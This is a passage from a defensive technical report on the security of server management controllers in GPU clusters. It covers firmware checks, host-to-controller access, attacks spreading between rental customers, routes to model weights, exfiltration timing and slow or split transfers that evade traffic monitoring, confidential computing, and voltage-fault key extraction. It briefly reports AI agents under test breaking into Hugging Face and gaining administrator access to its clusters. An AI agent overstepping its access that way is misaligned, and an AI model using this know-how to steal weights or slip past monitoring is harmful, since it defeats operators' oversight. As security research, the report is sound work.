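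The number of signed programs makes this worse. *Signed and Dangerous*, by Matrosov and Pagani, examines Secure Boot, the host firmware's signature check on the software it starts. The paper reports 7,157 different modules that at least one of 4,000 recent firmware images would accept. The average image accepted about 1,500, and a flaw in any of them could let an intruder bypass the check. One module with such a flaw had a signature that traced back to Microsoft, which then added 14 modules to its list of revoked software. Controllers accept far fewer programs than hosts do, but every old release that a controller still accepts poses the same kind of risk.

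CVE-2025-6198 shows the risk of a chain of trust that stops before the kernel. Supermicro advertised a root of trust in its documentation for the X13SEM-F, but Binarly found that it checked only the startup program. The researchers left that program unchanged and modified the kernel, which nothing checked at startup. Once the forged image had passed the faulty update check, the modified kernel ran every time the controller started. The January 2026 fix repairs the update check but doesn't by itself extend the startup check to the kernel, and Ivanov's review of the fix doesn't mention such a change.

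The keys used to verify firmware can also be a weakness. In 2024, Supermicro corrected a problem known as PKfail, in which some of its products used keys that AMI had generated only as an example as the root of trust for the host's firmware. Binarly had also found test keys in the X13SEM-F's startup checks, and they were still there in September 2025. Supermicro replied that additional code checks the image with the company's real keys. Ivanov objects that the 2025 flaws show that any single step can fail, so each step has to be secure by itself.

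A startup check does not detect an intruder who breaks into a running controller and never writes to the flash. Restarting the controller removes such an intruder, but controllers can run for months without a restart. Scheduled restarts take little effort and usually leave the host running, so they are worthwhile on any controller with a working root of trust. On a controller without one, any forged firmware runs again after the restart.

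### What GPU servers have now

Recent GPU servers have most of these parts, at least according to their documentation. Supermicro's list of security features for its X12 to X14 and H12 to H14 families includes a silicon root of trust, automatic firmware recovery, downgrade protection, remote attestation and NIST SP 800-193. The list shows SPDM management as planned for the last quarter of 2024. NVIDIA fits its recent DGX servers with separate root-of-trust chips for the main controller and the controller on the GPU assembly, and the controllers in its NVLink switch trays support attestation.

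A feature list is weak evidence about a particular machine. Supermicro notes that some features don't apply to all products. The X12STL-F, an X12 board, had its root of trust switched off, and the X13SEM-F accepted downgrades in 2025 although the list includes protection against them. Binarly's results show that a buyer can't rely on the family name to tell which protections a board has. They don't show how common such gaps are, because Binarly tested only a few models and neither of these boards is typical of large GPU servers.

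There seems to be no public count of installed GPU servers with these protections enabled, or of operators who check the attestation reports their servers can produce. The second number is probably much smaller. To check the reports, an operator needs a list of approved measurements for every type of device and has to revise it with every update. The 712 controllers counted earlier in an eight-rack GB200 unit are of five types, each with its own firmware, and the GPUs, processors and network cards have firmware too.

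Binarly advises administrators to download firmware only from the maker and compare its hash with the published one. This protects against a doctored download, but not against an intruder who uploads a forged image directly. Before buying, an operator can ask the supplier whether the startup check covers the kernel and remaining files or only the startup program, and whether it is enabled when the server ships. The operator can then test one server of each model by using a programming device to write a harmlessly altered image to the controller's flash chip. If the controller starts normally, the root of trust has failed to block the altered image.

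## From a rented server to its controller and to other machines

Installing the forged firmware that Binarly built for Supermicro's boards required administrator rights on either the controller or the host's operating system. A customer who rents a whole physical GPU server (bare-metal rental) gets administrator rights on the operating system. On many servers, those rights are enough to take over the controller without knowing any of its passwords.

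The customer already controls the rented server, so access to its controller lets them do little more there during the lease. But it can let them leave code on the server when they return it. The controller is also connected to the management network, which may include the controllers of other customers' servers.

### Commands from the host without a password

The standard channel between the host and its controller is the Keyboard Controller Style interface, or KCS, named after the chip that handled the keyboard in early PCs. A driver in the host's operating system writes an IPMI command, byte by byte, into a small hardware register. The controller reads the command and writes back an answer.

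Over a network, an IPMI session begins with a login that ties it to an account. KCS has no sessions, so the controller has no account whose privileges it can check. Moore found that OpenBMC's code instead treats every KCS command as an Administrator's. Software on the host can therefore create a controller account, change a password or start a firmware update. Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* warns that any user who can reach the KCS driver can reconfigure the controller. Normally only root, the account with full rights on the host, can reach the driver.

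This design is sensible for a company that runs its own servers. The same people administer the host and its controller, and they can set up a new controller or replace a forgotten password without going through the network. The design is no longer sensible when the host's administrator is a rental customer whom the provider doesn't know.

Closing KCS can leave other routes from the host to the controller open. On HPE's iLO 4, a program on the host can use Redfish with full administrator rights over a separate internal channel. The controller accepts the program's requests because of where they come from, and lists the login method as "AutoLogin" in its reply. Lenovo's controllers create a special Redfish account for Lenovo's own tools on the host. An optional setting stops that account from managing users, restoring backups or resetting the controller.

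Some makers let a server's owner close KCS itself, but on Oracle's servers nobody can. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* describes a setting with three options: on, off, and off except for a few minutes while Lenovo's update tools run. Intel has a "Deny All" mode. OpenBMC can limit the host to a list of approved commands, but according to Moore this filter is off by default. In one of the filter's modes, the controller accepts every KCS command until the host's firmware has finished starting, and only then applies the list. This mode is safe only if no earlier customer has altered the host's firmware.

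Moore's advice to operators lists closing KCS second, after turning off IPMI on the network. He also suggests blocking the drivers in the host's operating system. That should help against an intruder with a limited account, but a customer with full rights can load them again.

### Pantsdown

Memory bridges in ASPEED's chips are circuits that let the host read and write the controller's memory directly, so the controller's software can't refuse an access as it can a KCS command. Andrew Jeffery, Stewart Smith and three other engineers found that these bridges were open on many servers. They nicknamed the flaw Pantsdown in their disclosure, *CVE-2019-6260* (2019).

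ASPEED built the bridges deliberately. Engineers use them to revive a controller during firmware development, and a host can use them to run the chip's hardware if the controller has no firmware. But the AST2400 and AST2500 chips start with several bridges switched on, and nothing checks who is using them. A program with full rights on the host could copy the controller's firmware, replace it, or change the login data in the controller's memory. It could also stop the controller's processor until someone cut the mains power.

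Firmware has to switch the bridges off after the chip starts. On one bridge, the obvious setting blocked writing but still allowed reading. Closing it completely also removed functions that some hosts needed, such as configuring serial ports. If the controller restarted with the wrong kind of reset, the bridges opened again until the firmware closed them. OpenBMC's developers wrote a fix, but each server maker had to adopt it for its own boards. Firmware from AMI and Supermicro also had the flaw.

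In October 2021, the security company Eclypsium told the server maker Quanta that its QuantaGrid D52B still had open bridges. Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown*, published in 2022, describes a test on a machine with the latest firmware from Quanta's website, which dated from April 2019, three months after the flaw became public. With full rights on the host, the researchers altered the controller's running web server so that the next connection to the login page gave them control of the controller. Quanta had a fix by the time Eclypsium published, but supplied it to customers privately instead of posting it.

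Cloudflare also had D52B servers. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly report that some firmware versions in its fleet had the flaw and others didn't. The company patched the affected machines and detected no malicious activity. Logs are a poor way to detect this attack, though, because an attacker using the bridges doesn't open a login session or send anything across the management network.

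Many newer servers have the AST2600 chip, which the 2019 disclosure didn't examine. If the server maker has enabled the chip's root of trust, altered firmware shouldn't survive a restart. A cluster may still have older chips in its storage or management servers.

### Cloudborne: a change that reached the next customer

In 2018 Eclypsium tested whether a customer's changes to a controller's firmware would remain when the server was rented to someone else. It chose SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud, which used some Supermicro servers that Eclypsium already knew were vulnerable. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes the test and calls the problem Cloudborne.

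The researchers picked a data center with few machines of one type, to improve their odds of getting the same one twice. They recorded the serial number of the server they rented and confirmed that its controller had the newest available firmware. Then they installed a copy of that firmware with one harmless change, a single flipped bit in a comment in a text file. They also created an extra user with administrative access on the controller. After returning the server, they rented others from a different user account until they got one with the same serial number.

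The extra user was gone, but the altered firmware was still there because IBM's clean-up had not included reinstalling the firmware. The controller also still had the same root password and its old logs, from which a new customer could learn what the previous one had been doing.

The test proves that the route was open, and Eclypsium points out that making such a change took no hacking skill. But the changed bit had no effect, so the test isn't evidence that anyone had attacked a SoftLayer customer.

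IBM rated the problem as low severity and argued (IBM, 2019) that a controller's limited processing power and memory make these attacks difficult. Eclypsium scored the problem 9.3 out of 10 and replied that the controller is built to manage the host, and can reach the host's memory, files and keyboard as well as an outside network. Later evidence favored Eclypsium, because the iLOBleed implant ran on a similarly modest controller and repeatedly wiped its hosts' disks.

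IBM's remedy was stronger than its rating of the flaw suggests. It began reinstalling factory firmware on every controller, erasing the logs and generating new passwords before the server went to another customer. It did this even when a controller already reported the current firmware version, because Eclypsium's altered copy would have reported that version too. The Register (2019) reported that IBM found no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

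### What GPU clouds do between customers

According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, CoreWeave gives customers the physical machine, while Nebius and Crusoe give them virtual machines, even though neither splits a server between customers. A customer with full rights inside a virtual machine would have to break out of it before trying KCS or a memory bridge.

That obstacle helps but isn't reliable. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers. On some shared servers, the testers broke out of containers and virtual machines and gained root. The paper adds that the leading AI labs rent bare metal and generally give the provider only read access to their systems.

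Bare-metal providers now try to block customers' access to the controller entirely. Moore reports that they disable KCS. Lambda, another GPU cloud, operates the controllers itself and configures its BlueField network cards so that the host can't access them. NVIDIA offers such clouds a program called Infra Controller. Its first design principle is "The machine is untrustworthy", and NVIDIA lists locking down the controller and the host's firmware among the program's features.

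When a customer leaves, the program described in NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* restarts the host from a clean image, moves its network cards back to the provider's own network, erases the disks and clears the InfiniBand settings. If it can't erase an NVMe disk, the machine stays out of service.

The operator checks firmware less thoroughly, confirming that the host and BlueField card firmware matches the site's approved version or is due for an update. Operators reinstall the firmware manually only where site policy requires it. A provider could therefore follow the standard procedure and still rent out a server whose controller firmware nobody had reinstalled since the last customer. A version check wouldn't have caught the bit that Eclypsium flipped.

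This is tolerable if the lockdown held for the whole lease. On some Dell servers, the program has to lift the lockdown to erase the boot drives and then restore the lockdown, so an operator should confirm that it's back on before the next customer arrives.

Attestation would be a better check, but it's optional too. NVIDIA's program runs measured boot, which records what the host starts, only if the provider has enabled it. In its permissive mode, the provider's policy determines what a bad result means. Lambda lets customers run their own check with the server's TPM, a chip that stores these measurements. But a clean TPM report is mainly evidence about the host, so to know what the controller is running, the customer needs a signed report from the controller's own root of trust.

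In 2019 Eclypsium advised customers to consider reinstalling the firmware on servers they had just rented. A good lockdown now blocks customers from doing this as well as blocking attacks, so they have to rely on the provider. Customers have reason to ask whether the provider reinstalls controller firmware after every lease, and how, because an infected controller can pretend to install an update sent through it.

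Recent research suggests that some clouds are still easy to break into from a rented server. Katchinskiy and Kadkoda (2026), in *Too Close to the Metal*, report that they rented GPU servers and used them to reach the servers' own controllers, shared storage and the InfiniBand network. Demirkapi (2025), in *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, describes using methods he calls decades old to hijack installation processes and plant lasting firmware implants in bare-metal clouds that customers use for machine learning.

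### From one controller to its neighbours

An Administrator account on one controller isn't enough to attack the rest of the management network, because it gives access only to that controller's own functions. The intruder has to run their own programs on the controller. The ASPEED bridges allow this directly, but someone who came in through KCS needs another step, such as installing forged firmware or exploiting a flaw like the one CoreWeave's testers found in Supermicro's email settings. The intruder then controls a small Linux computer connected to the management network.

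How much an intruder can reach from a compromised controller depends on the network's layout. IBM said in 2019 that each customer's controllers were on a private network, separate from the networks used for other customers and unrented machines. On a flat network, where all controllers can exchange traffic, the intruder can try IPMI's password leak and the login bypasses on every other controller. Controllers of the same type in a GPU cluster run the same firmware, so a bypass will probably work on nearly all of them or almost none.

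Each of Cloudflare's management networks is reachable only from within its own data center, and administrators have to go through a guarded intermediate machine. These are good measures against outsiders, but they don't stop an intruder who enters the management network through a host. For that reason, Moore recommends a separate network for each controller.

Nanos and colleagues found that some GPU clouds had left the controller network open to customers, which exposed information about other customers. At one provider, they combined several kinds of weakness to get from one customer environment into another and run code there. They owned both environments, and the provider has since fixed the weaknesses. Because the attack combined several weaknesses, it doesn't prove that an open controller network alone would have been enough to run code in another customer's environment.

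Shared passwords make all of this easier. An intruder who runs code on a controller can probably read its IPMI passwords and try them on neighboring controllers. If the controller doesn't store a password, the intruder can alter the login page to record what administrators type, according to Eclypsium. In a GPU cluster, the intruder might not have to wait for an administrator to log in, because the management software logs in automatically.

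The US government warned in a 2013 alert on IPMI that a password shared by a group of computers gives access to all of them. Lava's researchers found in 2026 that stolen logins still often work on several management interfaces in the same environment, according to Techzine.

Factory passwords are part of the problem. Moore found 1,442 Dell devices that still had the default password Dell used for all of them. He also recovered the factory passwords of 694 HPE controllers in use at 84 organisations. HPE gives each unit a different password, but many are just eight digits, so one GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Only six of the 694 controllers were on the public internet, so the other passwords would be useful mainly to someone already inside the network.

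### Commands through trusted software

An intruder may not need to attack the controller if software with a valid login will pass on their commands. OpenStack Ironic, an open-source program that installs and manages physical servers, had such a flaw until July 2026. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-54423, which Dmitry Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson found.

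Ironic can forward raw IPMI commands to the controller unchanged, which administrators need for manufacturers' extensions to the standard. Ironic restricted one way of calling this function to system administrators. But users can also add their own steps when deploying a server, and the function was available as a step without that restriction. Anyone allowed to deploy a server, or to start manual cleaning or servicing with steps of their choice, could therefore have Ironic send any IPMI command to that server's controller.

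A long password wouldn't have helped, because Ironic has the password. Closing KCS wouldn't have helped either, because the command arrives over the management network from a machine that belongs there. What the user could do depended on the controller and the rights of Ironic's account. An account with Administrator rights can use standard IPMI commands to create accounts and change passwords.

To exploit the flaw, a user needed direct access to Ironic, which a cloud might not give its customers, and could send commands only to the controller of the server in question. But a customer could have reached one controller after another by repeatedly renting and returning servers, much as Eclypsium's researchers did when looking for their old machine.

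The fix forbids raw commands in certain provisioning steps. OpenStack warns that this may break routines in clouds that depend on those commands, so some operators have a reason to delay the fix. The advisory reports no attacks. The head node in an NVIDIA cluster is trusted in the same way, and its owner should check which requests it will forward as well as who can log in to it.

### What attackers have been seen to do

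Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers working on their own or rented machines. Most recorded attacks went the other way, from a controller to its host, as in the 2018 JungleSec ransomware campaign. iLOBleed's operators may have started on the host, but how they got in is unknown.

There seems to be no public case of a customer leaving an implant for the next customer, or of an intruder moving from controller to controller through a GPU cloud. This is only mildly reassuring, because a provider that doesn't compare controller firmware between leases has no good way to notice an implant, and access through a memory bridge leaves no login record.

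However, intruders have gained broad control of AI infrastructure from the inside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to several of its Kubernetes clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, the clusters had no rule against containers with privileged access to the host machine. Their account doesn't mention controllers, but an intruder with full rights on a physical server can try KCS next, so operators have reason to close KCS even on servers they never rent out.

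## From the controller to the host and to model weights

A controller holds no model weights, so an intruder who has taken one over still has to reach the host or the GPUs. The best public account of that step comes from NVIDIA's security researchers, who attacked the MegaRAC firmware on one of the company's products. They started with only network access to the controller and ended with a lasting change to the server's firmware.

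### NVIDIA's audit of MegaRAC

*Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023) presented the attack, which chained about a dozen flaws, at DEF CON in August 2023. NVIDIA published the work again in 2025, with 18 flaws and nine working exploits. The team had no source code and worked from a firmware image taken from a device. It reported the flaws to AMI.

The researchers could get onto the controller either by guessing a password from the code that IPMI sends before login or, without a password, by exploiting MegaRAC's failure to check the length of the text it received at login. Modern systems make such errors hard to exploit, for example by loading programs at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run anything stored as data. This firmware did neither, and the team found the exploit easy to write. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25528* (2023) records a similar error in the controller of the DGX H100,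 an eight-GPU server, with a severity of 9.8. NVIDIA fixed that error in firmware version 23.08.18, but it is unclear whether it was one of the 18.

Two of the controller's interfaces, both on by default, gave ordinary logged-in users far more access than they should have had. One let them query the account database, and the key that decrypted the passwords was stored beside them. The other let them read and write any part of the running IPMI program's memory.

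From the controller, the team used the remote keyboard and screen to change the settings that the host's bootloader passes to the operating system. The host then started at a command prompt without asking for a username or password. This worked because Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on startup software, was off. Had it been on, an intruder could have used the same remote console to turn it off in the firmware's setup menus, unless a password protected those menus. From the command prompt, the team could read everything on the host's disk because the disk was unencrypted.

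The researchers also bypassed the menus by using the controller's interface for reading and writing the flash chip that stores the host's firmware and its settings. They switched Secure Boot off this way, and NVIDIA stresses that they tested the attack on a real system. A menu password should make no difference, because the change goes straight to the chip.

An earlier flaw in the DGX A100 exposed the same chip, the host's firmware flash, to writes from the host. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2022-42275* (2023), that server's controller accepted the host's IPMI write requests without checking who sent them, which bypassed the Secure Boot protections.

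The conditions were therefore fairly ordinary: an exposed controller with unpatched firmware, Secure Boot off or changeable, and an unencrypted disk. An operator can fix the last two without waiting for AMI, although the flash interface weakens any protection that depends on settings stored in that chip. New boot settings take effect only when the host restarts, which kills any running job. The restart is visible, but machines in a large GPU cluster fail and restart so often that one more may not get much attention.

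### Other ways into the host

*The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* (Soler and Waisman, 2018) had already described the general route, in which an attacker on the management network uses the controller's flaws or its password to take over the host. Others have since mapped several more connections between the controller and the host.

Some of these connections are part of normal startup. When a Dell server starts, its host firmware finds virtual disks supplied by the controller and runs Dell's setup software from them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that a compromised controller could change what those disks contain. In Dell's firmware, the commands that manage the disks are registered at the User level, the same level as the command for reading a temperature sensor.

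Servers other than NVIDIA's also have a wire from the controller to the host's firmware chip. *Modchips of the State*, a 2018 talk at the 35C3 conference, describes this wiring as typical. The controller needs it to repair a host whose firmware is too damaged to start.

Controllers also have limited side connections to the main processors, called APML on AMD and PECI on Intel, for reading temperatures and setting power limits. Moore found that six makers' firmware makes AMD's write command available to User-level accounts and passes the values to the processor unfiltered. The AMD registers he lists cover power limits, cooling, error reporting and memory throttling. Someone with such an account could probably slow or crash a server this way, but changing a power limit would not let them copy files.

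Direct memory access would be much more useful to a thief. It lets graphics cards, disks and other devices on the PCI Express link read and write the host's memory without involving its processors. The controller is on that link because it supplies the host's screen image. HPE's iLO 4 has a 16-megabyte window through which the controller and the host share memory. In 2019, researchers helping a victim of NotPetya, a destructive malware, used an iLO 4 to read the malware's encryption keys from the memory of a host it had locked. An intruder could look for a disk encryption key in the same way.

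The window has a fixed size and position. Moore's tool can reach all of an iLO 4 host's memory, but only with HPE's driver on the host.

In his DEF CON talk, Moore described direct access to the host's memory from the controller as proven on the iLO 4 and in progress on ASPEED's chips. The older AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the lowest 4 gigabytes of the host's memory, about 0.2 percent of the memory in a server with 2 terabytes. The AST2600 is harder to use for direct access. One of its other internal links can write to any address in the host's memory but can't read, so an attacker could change a program on the host to do the reading.

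Another obstacle is the IOMMU, a unit in the host's processor that restricts which memory each device can access. Moore confirms that it can block the controller's access. But the host's firmware settings determine whether the IOMMU is on, and he lists changing those settings through the controller as a way around it. Some virtualization software also opens guests' memory to devices, including the controller.

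### The commands that reach the host

Moore's inventory of IPMI commands gives an idea of how much of this is built in. He sorted 1,498 entries, covering 19 vendors and 34 product generations, by what they reach. The inventory has 1,294 distinct commands, since some appear in more than one entry.

| What the command reaches | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory or firmware chips directly | 252 | 17% |
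| Firmware settings, firmware passwords and boot order | 405 | 27% |
| Information about the host, such as crash records | 381 | 25% |
| Console, virtual disks and power | 460 | 31% |

The last group contains the everyday functions that operators buy a controller for. The 252 entries in the first group are the most worrying, because administrators seldom need them and few operators will know they exist. At 17 of the 19 vendors, for instance, a command can send any message on the small internal bus that connects memory modules, power supplies and expansion cards.

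The inventory counts what the firmware contains, and a particular server may disable or restrict a command, so the table does not show 1,498 ways to break into a host.

### Where the weights are

An intruder who controls a tray's controller may want to steal the model's weights. The weights pass through storage, the network, host memory and GPU memory, and the controller has different access to each.

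**Encrypted storage.** A controller normally can't read files on the host's disks, but it can restart the host from an image that the intruder supplies, and that system can access any disk the host can. If the disks are encrypted, whether the intruder can read the data depends on how the host gets its decryption key. Encryption doesn't help if the key is stored on an unencrypted part of the disk, or if a key server identifies machines only by their network address. A TPM, the chip that stores startup measurements, can withhold the key unless the host has started approved software with approved boot settings. The intruder's system would then have access only to encrypted data.

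The attacker's remaining option is to let the approved system start and then steal the key from memory. The NotPetya case is a precedent, but on one old model of controller. No public work repeats it on a current GPU server.

In a large cluster, the weights usually arrive over the network from shared storage, passing through the BlueField cards but not the tray's main controller. NVIDIA documents a way to load boot software onto a card through the card's own controller. An intruder who used this to load altered software could copy the traffic, if the card accepted that software. The copied weights would be encrypted if the host and the storage system encrypt the connection between themselves, but readable if the operator has moved the encryption onto the card to save work for the host. This attack has apparently never been demonstrated with model weights.

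On their way to the GPUs, the weights usually pass through the host's memory in readable form. An intruder with full rights on the running host can copy them there, or simply open the files as the legitimate program does. Copying them from the controller alone would be very hard. The iLO 4's window into host memory holds about 16 MB, so an intruder copying a terabyte of weights would have to catch some 60,000 pieces as each passed through the same small area. The ASPEED chips' limited access is also much better suited to finding a key or altering a program than to copying a model. Nobody has publicly shown a bulk copy of weights made from the controller.

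Weights stay longest in GPU memory, since a model that serves customers may run for weeks. The controllers' documented connections to the GPUs carry temperatures, inventory, resets and firmware updates, but not the contents of memory. Recent NVIDIA GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which is an obstacle to replacing it with malicious firmware. An intruder is again more likely to go through the host, whose driver can copy data back from the GPU. Restarting the host to get in wipes the GPUs' memory, so the intruder then has to wait for the cluster's software to reload the model, which it may well do automatically.

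Researchers have demonstrated most of the individual steps, but no public case or demonstration seems to cover the whole path from compromising a controller to copying a model. I don't find that very reassuring, because once an intruder has full rights on a host that can read the weights, the rest is ordinary file copying, which researchers have no reason to publish a demonstration of.

### How long a terabyte takes

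The intruder also has to copy the weights out of the data center. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. The controller's management port carries 1 gigabit per second, so the copy takes at least 2.2 hours. The controller may be slower than that, because its small processor has to take the data from the host, encrypt it and send it. At 10 megabytes per second, the copy takes about 28 hours.

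| Way out | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One of the host's 800-gigabit ports | 100 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| Management port at full speed | 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours |
| Management port, slower controller | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| Management port, deliberately slow | 0.39 MB/s | 30 days |
| Serial console at a common speed | 0.012 MB/s | 2.8 years |

The management port is far slower than the host's own ports, but it may be less closely watched. NVIDIA's researchers warn that controllers often run outside an organisation's usual security monitoring. Moore notes that many servers have an internal network link that connects the host to the controller without a switch. A program on the host could send the weights over that link and out through the management network, where nobody would expect them.

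A copy at full speed should be easy to notice if anyone is measuring traffic. If a controller normally sends out one kilobyte of sensor readings and log entries per second, it would take 32 years to send a terabyte at that rate. Most large transfers on a management network, such as firmware updates and disk images, go to the controller, so a large flow away from it is suspicious.

However, an alarm has to lead to a block within minutes to save most of the model. A 2.2-hour copy can finish in one night and a 28-hour copy in one weekend, so a review of the traffic figures on Monday morning would come too late.

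A slower theft is harder to detect. Spread over 30 days, the copy needs about 3 megabits per second, which could pass for a remote-console video session, though few such sessions last a month. The thief could also reduce each parameter from 16 bits to four before sending the model, which lowers its quality somewhat but cuts every transfer time in the table to a quarter.

Counting each controller's traffic separately can also miss a theft split across many controllers. If an intruder controlled all 144 main controllers in an eight-rack unit and each sent a different part of the model at 10 megabytes per second, copying the whole model would take under 12 minutes, and each controller would send only 7 gigabytes. The combined traffic, about 11.5 gigabits per second, would still stand out at the border between the management network and outside networks, so that is a better place to measure than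 the individual ports.

None of this helps against the theft of a key. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes and fits in a single packet. An intruder who already has the encrypted files from elsewhere needs only the key from the controller.

### Whether confidential computing shuts the controller out

The usual defense against these attacks is confidential computing, which uses processor features to encrypt and isolate a workload's memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. If that works, the controller should no longer be part of the weights' trusted computing base, since taking over the host wouldn't let an intruder read them.

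*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a setup in which the workload runs in a virtual machine on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both features prevent a potentially malicious hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, from reading the protected machine's memory. SEV-SNP builds on AMD's older memory encryption by adding protection against tampering. The GPU is outside the processor, so data sent to it passes through an area of memory that anyone on the host can read. The driver and the GPU therefore establish a shared key and encrypt everything they put in that area.

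NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks, attempts to load old and vulnerable software, replayed messages and basic physical attacks, such as a recording device on the link between the processor and the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Nertney and Mandakolathur call access to the baseboard management controller "extremely powerful". In confidential mode, they write, the GPU closes every management path that could reach a customer's data and leaves the controller with only basic health readings. It also turns off the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, from which an observer might infer what the GPU is doing.

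The protection depends on the order of events. The weights' owner keeps them encrypted and stores the key on a separate server, and the virtual machine starts without it. The processor and the GPU then each produce a signed report of what they are running. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. The owner's server releases the decryption key only if both reports are acceptable. NVIDIA describes the same order for its Blackwell GPUs, where a workload has to pass attestation before it receives any secrets.

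This design holds up well against most of the routes described so far. An intruder who starts the host from another disk gets encrypted files, and the unapproved system can't produce the reports needed for the key. TDX and SEV-SNP also protect against direct reads of the host's memory, because they let devices access only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, and those hold encrypted data. The processor enforces this restriction itself, so disabling the ordinary IOMMU protection shouldn't defeat it. On the H100, software can turn off confidential mode through the management side, but the change requires a reset that erases the GPU's memory, and a properly configured key server would then not release the key.

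The claim that the controller is outside the trusted computing base is therefore largely right for reading the weights on such a machine, but less so for a whole company. The key server has a controller too, and an intruder who takes over that server could have the key released to a machine of their choice. The same is true of the computer that decides which reports are acceptable. Any other machine that holds a readable copy of the weights, perhaps for testing or format conversion, needs the same protection, because the intruder will otherwise target it.

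Outsiders can also check NVIDIA's part of the design only to a limited extent. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examined it by modifying the driver's kernel module, the only open-source component, and running experiments. The researchers reported several security findings to NVIDIA, but could only make reasoned guesses about how the components they couldn't test work. A customer who relies on confidential mode still trusts a good deal of closed firmware, though it is NVIDIA's firmware in the GPU rather than the controller's.

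Another limit is that confidential computing, though a realistic choice for serving a model on eight-GPU servers, is much harder to apply to a large training run. On the older Hopper GPUs, the mode that joins eight GPUs leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, but in August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still gave eight as the largest number of GPUs for one protected virtual machine, too few for a model spread over a 72-GPU rack. The processors they list are Intel's and AMD's, while the GB200 and GB300 racks use NVIDIA's own. Leading AI labs also tend to rent bare metal, as Nanos and colleagues reported, and would have to move their work into virtual machines to use these features.

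### Power and voltage

Confidential computing doesn't stop a controller from switching the machine off. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that a hostile operator can cut a virtual machine's network or the GPU's power, and that software can't prevent it. The weights stay secret because the keys in the processor and GPU disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. But an intruder who had taken over a few hundred controllers could still halt a training run and threaten to do it again.

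Control over the processor's voltage is more troubling because it can also break secrecy. A processor that receives slightly too little voltage keeps running but makes occasional mistakes, and a mistake at the right moment can reveal a secret key. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that a controller can cause such mistakes on a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, a server board whose controller shares an internal bus with the chip that regulates the processor's voltage.

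Their target was SGX, an older Intel feature that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The protected program was signing messages with RSA, a common method whose private key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone may know their product, N. To save time, the program computes the signature once for p and once for q and combines the results. If a fault spoils only the half for q, the faulty signature s gives p away:

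gcd(s^e − m, N) = p

Here e is the public part of the key, m is the message in the form the program signs, and gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. Dividing N by p then gives q, and with it the private key.

Chen and Oswald ran the test 253 times in about nine hours while the controller gradually lowered the voltage. They caused a fault in 194 runs and recovered the complete private key in 66, or 26 percent of all runs. On average, they had a usable fault within nine minutes. They needed full rights on the host or access to the controller, but did not have to touch the machine during an attack.

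Raising the voltage was simpler and more destructive. Chen and Oswald drove a processor with a specified maximum of 1.52 volts to about 2.84 volts, which permanently destroyed it within seconds. They repeated this on a second processor and then stopped, partly because of the cost. On an ASRock board with a different regulator, they could only force the power off, but someone then had to unplug the server before it would work again. An intruder who forced the power off this way across a GPU cluster could cause days of manual work, or could destroy processors if the boards allowed overvolting.

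SGX also has attestation, but it didn't help because its reports don't cover the controller's firmware, which is on a separate chip, or the board's wiring. Intel had earlier blocked a similar attack by preventing software from using the processor's own voltage setting, but the controller bypasses that setting. Chen and Oswald also recommended protecting the program that signs SGX's reports against faults. If an intruder could extract its key, they could forge a report that a key server couldn't distinguish from a real one.

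Supermicro acknowledged the problem in 2022 and said it was looking into fixes for the X11 generation. It also lent the researchers an X12 board, which already had three defences: signed controller firmware, a filter that blocked IPMI commands to the voltage regulator, and no connection between the regulator and the host's processor. Intel found that its own server boards were unaffected and didn't comment on the effect on SGX.

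The first of those defences looks weaker now, because Binarly's forged images passed the signature check on other X12 boards until Supermicro released fixes in January 2026. An intruder who runs their own firmware on the controller may also be able to bypass a filter that is part of the original firmware. Nobody has published a test of this, so it is unclear whether voltage attacks could return on X12 boards.

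It is just as uncertain whether the method works against the features that would protect model weights. Chen and Oswald didn't test TDX, SEV-SNP or a GPU. Buhren and colleagues had earlier used voltage faults to extract secrets from the AMD security processor behind SEV, but their attack required physical access to the board. A controller that could adjust the same voltage precisely enough might remove that requirement. GPU servers have many more regulators than the boards in these experiments, and there seems to be no public survey of which ones a controller can adjust.

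Chen and Oswald doubt that signed firmware alone can solve this, because a later flaw could give an attacker access to the same bus again. They recommend regulators with a voltage limit built into the hardware, and processors that monitor their own supply and can detect a fault. A buyer planning to rely on confidential computing can ask the server maker whether the controller can set the processors' and GPUs' voltages, and what limits the controller if its firmware is malicious.

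## Isolating the management network and running it safely

An intruder who can't send traffic to a controller over the network can't exploit its login flaws remotely or collect its password hashes. Isolating the management network therefore helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet. Isolation doesn't protect a controller from the host it manages, and it tends to weaken as people repair and extend the cluster.

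### What isolation consists of

A dedicated port gives the controller its own access rules, so an opening in the server's firewall no longer exposes it. But the host can still reach its controller through KCS or an internal network link.

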